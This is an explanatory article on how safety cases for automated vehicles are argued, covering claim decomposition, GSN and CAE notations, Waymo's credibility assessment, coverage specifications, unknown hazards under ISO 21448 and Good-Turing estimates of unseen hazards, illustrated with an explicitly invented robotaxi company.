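# Completeness and robustness of safety arguments for automated vehicles

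## What a safety case is and what makes it credible

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and aircraft have written safety cases for decades. Developers of automated vehicles now write them to justify putting driverless cars on public roads. Their safety cases cover the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. An ADS normally has an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers designed it to operate.

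The credibility of a safety argument depends largely on its completeness and robustness. An argument is complete when a supported claim addresses every item in a coverage specification, which is an explicit list or space of the hazards, conditions or scenarios that the argument must cover. It is robust when its conclusion stays adequately supported even if a sub-claim proves false or some evidence proves weak. Both properties describe the argument rather than the car. *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, from the robotaxi company Waymo (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), points out that whether an argument is well or poorly made does not show whether the automated driving system (ADS) is good or bad.

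*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea of a safety case to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. A British Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, found that the safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. He concluded that a competent one would have saved the aircraft.

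### Claims, argument steps and evidence

A claim is a statement that the argument must establish. It must be true or false, so "the car stops at red lights" can be a claim but "traffic light testing" cannot. The top claim is usually too broad for any single test to settle, so engineers break it into narrower sub-claims that are meant to establish it together, a step called decomposition. They repeat this step, as Wagner and Carlan (2024) explain in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, until evidence directly supports each sub-claim at the bottom. The evidence can be almost anything relevant, such as a hazard analysis, a software inspection, a test report or crash statistics.

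Any decomposition of a claim into sub-claims is open to dispute, so it needs a side-claim, which explains why the sub-claims are enough. This idea goes back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who set out a general model of argument in the 1950s. Toulmin separated the data that support a claim from the warrant, which is the reason the data bear on the claim. He added backing for the warrant, a qualifier for the strength of the conclusion, and rebuttals, which are the circumstances in which the claim might fail. According to Hawkins, every notation for safety arguments builds on this model. Hawkins also stresses that most safety arguments are inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the claim probable but cannot prove it.

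Context specifies what the claims are about. In Hawkins's insulin pump example, the top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Before anybody can test that claim, the context must specify which pump is meant, what counts as adequate, and what counts as routine. An assumption, by contrast, is a statement deliberately left unsupported, and everything beneath it in the argument depends on its being true.

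Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, reserve the term "safety case" for the argument together with all the documents it cites, and call the argument alone a "safety assurance argumentation". Many writers use the two terms interchangeably.

### The usual top claim

For road vehicles, the top claim is usually the absence of unreasonable risk. The phrase comes from ISO 26262, the international standard on functional safety. The standard defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and unreasonable risk as risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts".

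Society's moral concepts do not set a numerical limit on risk, so engineers need two more terms to make the claim testable. An acceptance criterion represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, and a validation target is a value that developers use to argue that they have met the criterion. The residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the safety measures, has to fall within the criterion.

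Loba and colleagues favour this top claim because no vehicle on a public road is free of risk, and people who are simply promised safety may expect zero risk. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the claim demands too little. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) interprets absence of unreasonable risk to mean that a vehicle is not dangerous enough to be recalled, and compares this to food being non-toxic without being edible. In earlier slides, Koopman (2024) proposed that safety engineering should ensure that a system meets all its safety constraints, which are limits that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or other aspects of the system. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine might breach such a constraint while adding almost nothing to the average crash rate. The choice of top claim affects completeness because a broader claim requires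 the safety case to address more issues.

MISRA, a consortium of manufacturers, suppliers, consultancies and academics, leaves risk out of the top claim. In its *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), the claim for a transport service is that its providers have taken "all appropriate measures" to prevent harm to people. An auditor can check measures more easily than risk, but must still decide which measures are appropriate. MISRA explains "appropriate" as compliance with the appropriate legislation, workplace rules and engineering standards. A new kind of vehicle could comply with all of these and still hurt people too often if the standards do not yet adequately cover it.

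### An invented robotaxi service

Dunmere Rides is an invented company, and all its figures are invented. It wants to run 200 driverless cars in one city, on roads with speed limits up to 60 km/h, day and night, in dry weather and rain but not snow. Its top claim is that the service poses no unreasonable risk to people within this operational design domain (ODD). To keep the arithmetic simple, its only acceptance criterion is that the fleet as a whole has fewer than one injury crash per million kilometres.

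Dunmere's engineers have written a hazard log with 120 entries, of which 70 cover driving behaviour, 30 hardware faults and 20 operations. They support the top claim with four sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Statement | Main evidence (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| C1, hazards identified | The log contains every credible hazard of the service in its ODD | Hazard analyses by two separate teams |
| C2, driving behaviour | The ADS controls the 70 behavioural hazards | 40,000 simulated scenarios, all run in one simulator |
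| C3, hardware faults | After any of the 30 faults the car still comes to a safe stop | 300 trials with deliberately induced faults |
| C4, operations | Staff and procedures control the 20 operational hazards | Drills, audits and records of remote assistance |

The side-claim is that C1 to C4 are enough. It holds if every entry in the log falls under C2, C3 or C4 and the total residual risk is within the acceptance criterion.

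Waymo divides its top goal along similar lines. Favarò and colleagues distinguish architectural hazards, such as a blind spot caused by sensor placement; behavioural hazards, such as driving too close to other road users; and in-service operational hazards, such as badly secured cargo or an intruder in the car. They acknowledge that the categories overlap.

All four of Dunmere's sub-claims could be true and the top claim still false. MISRA's white paper splits a transport service into claims about the occupants, the vehicle, and the road network with its supporting services. It warns that meeting all three does not necessarily establish the top claim, because of emergent properties and because one party may make invalid assumptions about the work of another. At Dunmere, the hardware team might count a stop as safe because a recovery crew arrives within ten minutes, while the operations team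 has hired crews for only two stops a night. If a sensor heater fails on 40 cars one cold evening, there will be too few crews to clear them from the traffic lanes in time, even though each team's evidence was good on its own assumptions.

Dunmere makes no claim about traffic lights or lane markings either, since the city maintains those. Its argument includes assumptions about them instead. MISRA observes that no single organisation is responsible for checking whether such assumptions hold across a whole road transport system, and recommends that each organisation at least write down the significant ones.

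### Two notations

Most authors who draw their arguments as diagrams use the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, maintains its definition, currently the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Rectangles hold claims, called goals. Parallelograms hold strategies, which briefly describe how sub-goals support their parent. Circles, called solutions, refer to items of evidence. An oval marked A holds an assumption, and an oval marked J holds a justification, the reason for a claim or strategy. Lines with solid arrowheads mean "supported by", and lines with hollow ones mean "in the context of". The diagram must not contain loops, so no claim can end up supporting itself.

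In GSN, Dunmere's top claim would be a rectangle linked to a context element that cites the ODD. The levels below the claim would show a strategy such as "argue over categories of hazard", then four rectangles for C1 to C4, and eventually circles for the test reports.

Two rules for reading these diagrams matter for completeness and robustness. First, the arrows from a goal to its sub-goals together make a single assertion that the sub-goals, if all true, are sufficient to establish the goal. Second, when an author places two strategies under one goal, the goal needs both under the standard. Two lines of argument in a GSN diagram therefore do not show that one would still support the claim if the other failed.

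SCSC's GSN standard illustrates the assumption symbol with a strategy that appeals to the elimination of all hazards, alongside an assumption that all credible hazards have been identified. The notation allows this, but the argument's completeness then depends entirely on an assumption that, by definition, has no supporting evidence. Dunmere's engineers made the same statement a claim, C1, which they then had to support. The standard acknowledges that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true, but lets readers see the argument and challenge it.

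The other common notation is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which the consultancy Adelard set out in a 1998 manual. It has fewer kinds of element. Claims rest on sub-claims or evidence, and an argument element between them explains why the support is enough. Dunmere's side-claim would fit naturally in that argument element. Waymo uses a modified form of CAE, written in tables instead of diagrams, with extra columns for the limitations of each argument and for counter-arguments, including the reasons for rejecting alternatives. It added those columns to guard against confirmation bias, the habit of collecting only what supports a conclusion already reached.

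### Three uses of "credible"

In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (2019), Koopman, Kane and Black draw lessons from good and faulty safety cases they had seen, mostly for autonomous ground vehicles. They discuss separately the credibility of different types of argument, such as conformance to a standard, field testing, simulation and formal verification.

Field testing shows how they reason. In 2016 American roads saw 1.18 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or about one per 85 million. Call this mean distance M. If fatal crashes arrive at random at a constant rate, the probability of seeing none over a distance t is e^(−t/M), which falls to 5% when t is about 3M. A fleet therefore needs 255 million miles without a death before its operator can be 95% sure that it does at least as well as the human average. With r deaths along the way, the required distance becomes

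t = M × χ²(0.95, 2r + 2) / 2,

where χ² is the 95% point of the chi-square distribution with 2r + 2 degrees of freedom. One death raises the requirement to 403 million miles and two raise it to 535 million. A claim of safety after a few million test miles is not credible in this sense, however well the cars drove.

Driving many test miles is also not enough by itself, because the roads, weather and obstacles in testing must match those of deployment. Koopman and colleagues add that a developer generally cannot count miles driven before the last change that affects safety. They argue that even with a perfect simulator, a developer must still choose which events to simulate. They call an argument incomplete if it shows only that an ADS handles the situations in which humans often crash, because the ADS may fail in situations that humans manage without thinking. Other arguments assume that different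 kinds of perception fail independently of each other, but Koopman and colleagues hold that a credible case for the vehicle must argue for the safety of perception rather than assume it.

According to Favarò and colleagues, *Guidelines for Automotive Safety Arguments* (MISRA, 2019) links credibility to whether an independent assessor can judge if the argument and evidence are true and valid. On this view, an argument that the assessor could not follow would fail even if every step in it were good. MISRA published the guidelines after the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 began to require that a safety case rest on an argument. They cover only the safety case that ISO 26262 calls for, and that standard deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. It does not cover a car that misjudges a scene while all its parts work as designed.

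Waymo uses the word "credibility" most broadly, to cover all the qualities in UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". Waymo found no agreed way to establish credibility in the other documents it surveyed, so it developed its own, the Case Credibility Assessment.

### Waymo's Case Credibility Assessment

Waymo decides whether its cars are ready by combining many methodologies, such as hazard analysis, simulated collision tests and monitoring on the road, rather than relying on any single one. It therefore has to assess both the quality of each methodology and whether they make sense together. Favarò and colleagues make this assessment with a top-down part on the argument, a bottom-up part on the evidence, and a check on implementation that covers both.

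To judge the argument's credibility, assessors first check the reasonableness of each acceptance criterion. Dunmere would have to explain why it counts injury crashes and not, say, hard braking, and why the limit is one per million kilometres and not half that. Assessors then check the suitability of the argument as a whole, which means whether the criteria together satisfy the top goal and whether the case is logically sound and robust (for example, "absence of fallacies").

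The credibility of evidence has two components, confidence and coverage. The confidence assessment examines the rigour of the method that produced the evidence. This includes technical questions, such as whether Dunmere's simulator models braking correctly, and procedural ones, such as whether engineers run the tests the same way every time. The coverage assessment examines whether the analysis includes everything necessary and nothing else, and whether its cases represent the conditions of use. Dunmere's 40,000 scenarios would have poor coverage if only a dozen of them took place at night in the rain.

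Credibility of the implementation depends on whether the safety case matches what the company does. Waymo relies on monitoring, internal audits and regular updates of the case, all within its safety management system. For Dunmere, it could simply depend on whether remote staff follow the procedure described in the evidence for C4, or whether anyone revises the case after a software update.

The scheme also determines the form of Waymo's claims. Each acceptance criterion gets a claim with two sub-claims: that the criterion is reasonable, and that a named methodology provides credible evidence that the ADS meets it. In collision avoidance testing, for example, the criterion is that the Waymo Driver performs at least as well as NIEON, a model of an attentive human driver, across groups of scenarios and road users. Favarò and colleagues map this methodology onto a space with five dimensions: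 the potential severity of a conflict, the car's role in it, the capability involved, the condition of the ADS, and whether the criterion applies to single events or to aggregates. Collision avoidance testing covers only part of this space, so other methodologies have to cover the rest. It includes conflicts that somebody else starts but not those that the Waymo car starts, and its signal is weaker for the most severe cases.

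Completeness, meaning that every specified item has a supported claim, does not fall under a single heading in this scheme. Waymo puts coverage under evidence, but evidence can be broad even when the list of criteria is incomplete, and that gap concerns suitability, which is part of the argument. Favarò and colleagues say their choice of criteria depends on three assumptions: that they can identify a sufficiently exhaustive list of hazards, define indicators for each type of hazard, and define enough dimensions to state the completeness of the set of criteria.

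"Robustness" is an even looser term. Waymo's paper applies it to the argument, alongside freedom from fallacies, and to the evidence, alongside validity, where it means something like rigour. The paper does not define it in either place as a conclusion's ability to survive the failure of one of its supports. It comes closest when it remarks that several methodologies may cover the same part of the five-dimensional space, so that confidence builds up through overlap. Such overlap could provide this kind of robustness, but the paper describes a method and does not present the safety case itself, so an outsider cannot tell from it which parts of the space two methodologies cover, or whether the two depend on the same simulator.

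No standard appears to define completeness and robustness as a pair. The definition in UL 4600 contains neither word, and the one in ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, the general standard on assurance cases, requires a "convincing and sound argument". Loba and colleagues find that even the structure of GSN arguments is not standardised in the field. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) comes closest, though it is advice and not a standard. It aims for assurance cases that are "complete, coherent and proportionate", and says that existing standards offer little help in determining whether a case is sufficiently robust. Its glossary of assurance terms has entries for "comprehensive" and "confidence" but none for completeness or robustness. One chapter's reading list mentions four attributes that an earlier paper proposed for a sufficient argument: coverage, directness, dependence and robustness.

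### Validity, soundness and confidence

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true. Write T for Dunmere's top claim and S for the side-claim that C1 to C4 are enough. The argument is then

(C1 ∧ C2 ∧ C3 ∧ C4 ∧ S) → T,

and it is valid more or less by construction, since S states that the other four suffice. It would remain valid if the hazard log had missed 40 hazards. C1 would simply be false.

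A sound argument is valid and has true premises. SCSC's guidance applies this distinction to unfinished cases, where an argument may be valid but not yet sound because nobody has run the tests that would support it. Loba and colleagues instead call an argument sound when experts judge that its authors have dealt sufficiently with the remaining uncertainty. Their definition may be more practical because safety arguments are mostly inductive, but it makes soundness depend on the opinions of the experts consulted.

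A valid argument can still reach a false conclusion. In the formula above, T loses its support if any one of five statements is false, even though the logic is valid.

Confidence is a degree of belief in a claim. Hawkins recommends arguing for it separately. That Dunmere's cars stopped safely in all 300 fault trials belongs in the risk argument, which deals with the hazards themselves; that the trials reproduce real faults belongs in a confidence argument attached to that evidence. High confidence is compatible with low robustness. Dunmere's engineers might be 99% sure of C2 because their simulator is superb, and still have nothing to fall back on if it turned out to have a flaw. (How doubts about several claims add up is a further matter.)

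Dunmere's case is complete but not robust. Each of the 120 hazards in the log has a supported claim, but all 70 claims about driving behaviour rest on one simulator. If an engineer discovers that the simulator overstates tyre grip on wet roads, all the claims about driving in the rain lose their support at once, and so does the top claim.

An argument can also be robust but incomplete. Suppose the team had made no claim about three of the 120 hazards, including a loose horse on the road. Suppose also that the same cars, with unchanged software, had already driven 10 million representative kilometres in the city without a driver and had three injury crashes. With three crashes, the formula for field testing requires 7.75 million kilometres, so the record meets the acceptance criterion with 95% confidence, even without simulator evidence. If a claim about one hazard proved false, the top claim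 would still have adequate support by Dunmere's own criterion. The argument is therefore robust against that kind of error, though it is incomplete because it omits three hazards. Favarò and colleagues caution that aggregate measures used alone can miss poor performance in single scenarios. The cars may not have met a horse in those 10 million kilometres, in which case the record contains no information about how they would respond to one.

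## What it means for a safety argument to be complete

Dunmere's argument was incomplete without a claim about loose horses only because its engineers had put horses in the hazard log. If nobody had thought of horses, or of the other two hazards that lacked claims, the log would have had 117 entries and the very same argument would have been complete. Completeness is therefore a relation between an argument A and a coverage specification K:

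A is complete with respect to K if, for every item k in K, A contains a supported claim that addresses k.

A claim addresses a hazard if its being true would mean that the risk from that hazard is within the argument's limit. The claim is supported if its evidence or sub-claims meet the safety case's own standard of proof.

On this definition, a developer can make an argument complete by deleting items from the list K, and any argument is complete with respect to an empty list. The claim that a safety case is complete therefore means little until the developer names the list and defends it. The developer must address every item on the list and also show that the list captures what matters in the world.

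An auditor can check from the documents alone whether every hazard on the list has a claim supported by evidence. Whether the list covers the hazards that exist in the world is an empirical question, and nobody has a complete list to compare it with. In Dunmere's argument, C1 is the claim that the list is adequate, and C2, C3 and C4 address the hazards on it.

### A complete argument with a missing hazard

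Suppose a storm cuts the power to a junction in Dunmere's city, and a police officer steps in to direct traffic by hand. A Dunmere car detects the dead signals but classifies the officer as a stationary pedestrian. It treats the junction as an all-way stop, waits its turn, and pulls out just as the officer waves the cross traffic through.

The hazard log has no entry for hand signals. Two separate teams compiled it, but both began with crash records and a list of the car's functions. Human drivers in the city rarely crash because of hand signals, so the crash records hardly mention them. Dunmere had also assumed that the city maintains its traffic lights, so neither team had a reason to ask what happens when the lights go dark. An auditor would still find 120 entries and 120 supported claims. The argument is complete with respect to the log even though C1 is false.

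If the log does have an entry for "person on the carriageway", the list nominally includes the hazard, because the officer is a person on the carriageway. But if all the simulated people in Dunmere's tests are crossing the road, the tests don't cover hand signals. Broad entries make it easier to write an adequate list but harder to support the claims about it.

### Completeness and coverage

*Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts* (Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein, 2024) distinguishes completeness from coverage. A scenario concept sorts traffic into predefined categories of scenario for a particular purpose. The paper calls a concept sufficiently complete for a use case if it adequately captures all relevant driving situations, and treats this as a yes-or-no property. Coverage is the measurable extent to which a set of scenarios or parameter values represents an operational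 design domain (ODD) or a predefined set of scenarios.

The distinction depends on the level of detail. A logical scenario has parameters with ranges, such as a car that cuts in from the left at 20 to 60 km/h. A concrete scenario fixes every value. Speeds and distances vary continuously, so nobody can list all the concrete scenarios. Glasmacher and colleagues therefore apply completeness to the categories and coverage to the values within them. Their "completeness" is about whether the list is adequate, so at Dunmere it would bear on C1. A scenario concept could be complete in their sense even if nobody had yet made any claims about how the car drives.

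They write an argument in GSN whose top goal is that the scenario concept is complete, and then challenge each step. For a step such as "base scenarios capture all elementary constellations of road users", they state the counter-hypothesis that the base scenarios are incompletely defined, and look for evidence for or against it. They keep the step if the evidence refutes the counter-hypothesis, but if the evidence confirms it, either the step or the concept is inadequate. They treat concerns from regulators, simulation engineers, customers and society the same way.

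Some of the evidence comes from knowledge of the system. A radar cannot detect colour, for instance, so omitting colour does not make a concept incomplete for a function that uses only radar. Other evidence comes from traffic data. Glasmacher and colleagues used inD, a set of 13,499 trajectories recorded by drone at four German urban intersections. They wrote rules to detect each type of base scenario, meaning an elementary relation between the car under study and one other road user. With these rules, they detected 59,253 base scenarios, and every second of the recordings contained at least one.

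This is weaker evidence than it may sound, because a sufficiently vague set of categories would also leave no gaps. Glasmacher and colleagues guard against this by requiring positive definitions. For example, they would not accept "vehicle" and "non-vehicle" as categories unless somebody showed that the system needs no finer distinction. But the test covers only movement. They assumed a generic system that responds only to trajectories, and they left out perception problems, so the test would have treated Dunmere's police officer as a stationary pedestrian.

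They also plotted how quickly new scenario types and new starting speeds appeared as they processed more data. Both curves flattened, though different parameters needed different amounts of data. They acknowledge that four intersections are far from enough for a reasonable ODD. They also acknowledge that judging whether a curve has flattened enough requires occurrence probabilities and a confidence requirement from the wider safety argument. A concept that is complete today may also become incomplete when a new kind of road user appears.

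High coverage does not establish low risk either. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) points out that even 100% coverage by some criterion leaves the residual risk unknown. This is partly because testers have to divide continuous parameters into bins, and the choice of bins is arbitrary. If Dunmere divides speeds up to 60 km/h into bins of 10 km/h, it needs six tests for full coverage. With bins of 20 km/h it needs only three, though the car is no safer.

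Zhao and colleagues propose to measure the probability of failure in a randomly selected scenario,

θ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx,

where I(x) is 1 if the car fails in concrete scenario x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) describes how often x occurs in operation. A coverage figure contains no information about Op. A developer could fill every bin and still miss a narrow band of speeds in which the car fails, and the band might be one that the car enters every day.

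### Types of coverage specification

Developers can choose among several kinds of list, and each makes different omissions visible.

| Specification | Items | Gaps it helps to find | Gaps it tends to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard log | Potential sources of harm | Hazards without a control | Hazards that nobody thought of |
| ODD taxonomy | Road, weather and traffic conditions | Untested conditions | Rare combinations and sequences of events |
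| Scenario catalogue | Interactions over time | Untested manoeuvres | Events absent from its sources; harm unrelated to traffic |
| UL 4600 prompts | Topics for a safety case | Forgotten topics, such as towing | Hazards peculiar to one car or city |
| Waymo's evaluation space | Combinations of five attributes | Missing kinds of acceptance criterion | Single hazards within a combination |

An ODD taxonomy breaks the environment into factors. For example, the six-layer model, which Glasmacher and colleagues use, separates the road network, roadside structures, temporary changes to both, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. The number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added. If Dunmere described its ODD with ten factors of four values each, it would have 4¹⁰, or just over a million, combinations. It could much more easily make a claim about each of the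 40 values separately, but it would then have no claim about combinations such as heavy rain with low sun and fresh roadworks.

Scenario catalogues often start from crash types or expert experience. Glasmacher and colleagues find that the completeness of expert collections is difficult to trace, because the experts do not formally record their assumptions. Some catalogues also have a narrow scope. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), a scenario-based evaluation framework, covers only limited-access highways and excludes misuse and cybersecurity. Dunmere's service is urban, so it would need a different framework.

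UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, takes a broader approach. Each clause states a requirement and then lists relevant "prompt elements". According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the standard grades these prompts as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. UL explains that assessors emphasize whether the safety case is reasonably complete and well formed. The developer must also create a hazard log.

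UL 4600's prompts help developers avoid omissions. The standard's scope text, reproduced by GlobalSpec, describes the lists as non-exhaustive and the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptably complete safety case. A developer that answered every prompt would have an argument that is complete with respect to the prompts, but would still have to work out what is missing for its own vehicle. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, told Mobility Engineering that nobody could pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it.

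Waymo's specification for behavioural hazards is the five-dimensional space onto which it maps its methodologies, so the specification lists kinds of acceptance criterion instead of hazards. Favarò and colleagues base one dimension, potential severity, partly on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). Another dimension, conflict role, distinguishes the initiator, whose surprising behaviour starts a potential conflict, from the responder, who must act to avoid it. Behavioural capability covers compliance with regulations, conflict avoidance and collision avoidance. Functionality status is either normal or degraded, and the level of aggregation is either single events or rates over many events.

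With severity in three bands, this would give 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 combinations. Dunmere's engineers could go through them and ask, for example, what criterion applies when a car with a failed camera starts a conflict by breaking a traffic rule. They might never have thought of that question from the hazard log. But the loose horse and a swerving van could fall in the same combination, so that combination might have a criterion even if nobody had ever run a test with a horse.

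Waymo derived the dimensions from its own experience and presents them as a baseline. A later paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), describes similar spaces for architectural and operational hazards. These keep severity, functionality status and aggregation, but replace role and behavioural capability with domains such as sensing hardware, rider interaction and maintenance. A developer might sensibly use several of these specifications together, since a hazard missing from one may be obvious in another.

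### The objection from an open environment

Many safety engineers doubt that any such list can be adequate. Public roads are an open context, meaning that the developer cannot control or fully predict what appears there. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) traces many of the difficulties in assuring automated driving to this openness. Following earlier work by Burton and Herd, it describes how the complexity of the environment, noisy and limited observations, and the complexity of the system itself add to uncertainty about whether a claim in the safety case holds.

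In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023) describe a universe that seems to contain just two planets. Astronomers may be unsure of the planets' exact shapes, but they know about this gap and can narrow it by measuring. If there is also a third planet that they do not suspect exists, their model leaves it out, and measuring the first two planets' shapes more precisely will not reveal it. Gansch and Adee call this second kind of gap ontological uncertainty. They argue that developers can never completely disregard it in an open context, and that a safety case should show how they have addressed it.

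A single category such as "any object in the lane" includes infinitely many situations, so the infinite number of situations is not enough to support the objection. A developer can even make a list exhaustive by definition, by adding the entry "everything else". But completeness then requires a supported claim about "everything else", and it is hard to see what could support it. Testers cannot sample a category whose contents nobody can describe, except by exposing the vehicle to whatever situations arise in the real world.

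A partial answer is to reduce the number of things that matter instead of lengthening the list. Gansch and Adee include restricting the ODD among the ways to prevent uncertainty. Dunmere did this when it excluded snow, and it could also suspend the service during power cuts, but it cannot exclude every condition it has failed to anticipate.

### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the international standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but its specification or performance is insufficient. It divides scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows of them and whether they are hazardous.

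| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

*Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions* (Neurohr, 2023) presents triggering conditions as specific conditions of a scenario that initiate a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) sets out a sequence in which developers first specify the system and identify insufficiencies and triggering conditions. They then test the known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and evaluate the residual risk. If the risk fails the acceptance criteria at any stage, they modify the system and try again.

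At Dunmere, the scenario with the officer at the dark junction starts in Area 3. It moves to Area 2 once an engineer learns of the hazard, and to Area 1 if the team then changes the car so that it follows hand signals and verifies the change.

The standard thus largely accepts the objection, since it aims to minimise Area 3 but does not require anyone to show that the area is empty. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reports that the standard does not provide figures such as the number of hazardous scenarios or their probability of occurrence, and suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk. The standard's list of scenario factors is also not exhaustive, according to *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2021). ISO's 2022 edition also covers the operation phase, in which developers observe the deployed system and resolve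 new issues.

Whether this works depends on how the unknown hazards are distributed. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if a large share of triggering events belong to very rare types (a heavy tail), a developer may be unable to afford to discover enough of them.

Two invented cities show the effect. In the first, 10 types of unknown hazard each occur once per 10,000 km. In the second, 10,000 types each occur once per 10 million km. In both, a car meets an unknown hazard once per 1,000 km. After 50,000 km in each city, the developer will probably have seen every type in the first but only about 50 of the 10,000 in the second. Fixing all 50 would reduce the rate of encounters in the second city by only 0.5%.

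### Ontologies and causal models

An ontology here is a formal vocabulary of the things on the road, their properties and the relations between them. Engineers can use one to generate combinations that nobody has observed. Glasmacher and colleagues derive their base scenarios this way, from groups of mutually exclusive properties. They can therefore argue that the base scenarios are complete, provided that the properties are also complete.

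An ontology is good at exposing missing combinations of the things it includes, but of little help in finding things it leaves out. Suppose Dunmere's ontology has four signal states (red, amber, green and dark) and several types of road user. It will generate "dark signal, pedestrian in the junction", a combination neither team had considered, which might well prompt someone to think of a police officer directing traffic. But it cannot generate that hazard itself unless it includes a relation such as "directs", for one road user giving orders to another.

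Causal models list mechanisms instead of situations. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) proposes building safety cases for machine learning on a causal model of safety, and defines four categories of evidence to combine within it. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* applies causal modelling to hazard analysis and deriving safety requirements, using driving examples.

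One mechanism can account for many situations, which helps with completeness. Low sun, a polished tanker and a wet road at night might all reduce the contrast of a camera image, making the car more likely to miss a pedestrian. If Dunmere supports a claim that the car slows down whenever contrast falls below some level, the claim also applies to sources of glare that nobody has listed. It does not apply to the police officer, because the car saw the officer clearly but misread the officer's authority. That is a different mechanism, and if the model has no variable for it, it has the same problem as the two-planet universe.

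### Estimating what is missing

A statistical approach can attach a number to "everything else" without describing what it contains. It comes from work by I. J. Good and Alan Turing on German Enigma ciphers. Take n independent samples, sort them into types, and let f₁ be the number of types that appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next sample belongs to a type not yet seen is

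M̂ = f₁ / n.

If we set aside one of the n samples at random, its type is absent from the remaining samples exactly when that type appeared once. The chance of picking such a sample is f₁/n, and the chance that the next new sample belongs to an unseen type is nearly the same.

*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives a version that counts only types of interest, which in Dunmere's case are the hazardous ones. Suppose that Dunmere's engineers draw 50,000 one-kilometre stretches at random from recordings of ordinary taxi trips in the city. Reviewers label each stretch either as ordinary or with one type of hazard, and 12 hazard types turn up exactly once. The estimate is

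M̂ = 12 / 50,000 = 0.00024 per kilometre,

or 240 encounters with unseen types of hazard per million kilometres.

Dunmere's acceptance criterion is fewer than one injury crash per million kilometres. If each encounter with an unseen type led to an injury crash with probability q, these encounters alone would cause 240q injury crashes per million kilometres. To meet the criterion, q would have to be below 1/240, or about 0.4%, even with no allowance for the 120 hazards in the log. The estimate therefore replaces an unanswerable question about what "everything else" contains with a question about how well the car handles unseen types, but it does not show that the service is safe.

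Dunmere might support a low value of q with evidence that its cars slow down or stop when their sensors disagree. Gansch and Adee are sceptical of such measures for unsuspected phenomena, because designers can build in only what they know. They prefer to remove this kind of uncertainty by observing the system in use.

The estimate can also be imprecise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its expected squared error under the least favourable distribution is between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n. For n = 50,000, this gives a root-mean-square error of about 0.0035, almost 15 times Dunmere's estimate. The error may be far smaller in practice. For example, if five more hazard types appeared exactly twice, the usual approximation √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, where f₂ is the number of types seen twice, would give an error of about 0.00009.

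But the engineers do not know which distribution they face. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) describes distributions for which the estimate can be zero while some probability remains unseen, and reports that no estimator is reliable in relative terms without assumptions about the distribution. If Dunmere found no hazard types that appeared exactly once, it still could not conclude that it had found every hazard type.

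The calculation makes several other assumptions, and road data can easily violate them:

- The samples must be independent. Consecutive kilometres share a street and a storm, which is why Dunmere draws them at random from many trips.
- They must come from the same distribution as the future service. Taxi recordings from the summer say little about November, and people may behave differently around a car with no driver.
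- Reviewers must fix the types in advance. Splitting "animal on the road" into horse, dog and deer could turn one type seen three times into three types seen once.
- Reviewers must recognise a hazard when they see it. A taxi driver who obeyed a police officer without difficulty would produce a stretch that looks ordinary.

The result can depend mostly on how types are defined. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends Good-Turing reasoning to types that appear fewer times than a chosen threshold. Its data came from wearable motion sensors and hospital records, not cars. Adding sensor tilt and movement intensity to the definition of a state increased the number of states in one dataset from 14 to 78 and raised the share of probability in poorly represented states. With a still finer definition, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five observations.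 Merging states lowers this share but hides the variation within them. The paper also defines a version of the measure that weights each state by its consequences, which would suit road safety, although nobody can know the weight of an undiscovered hazard.

### Waymo's criterion for severe scenarios

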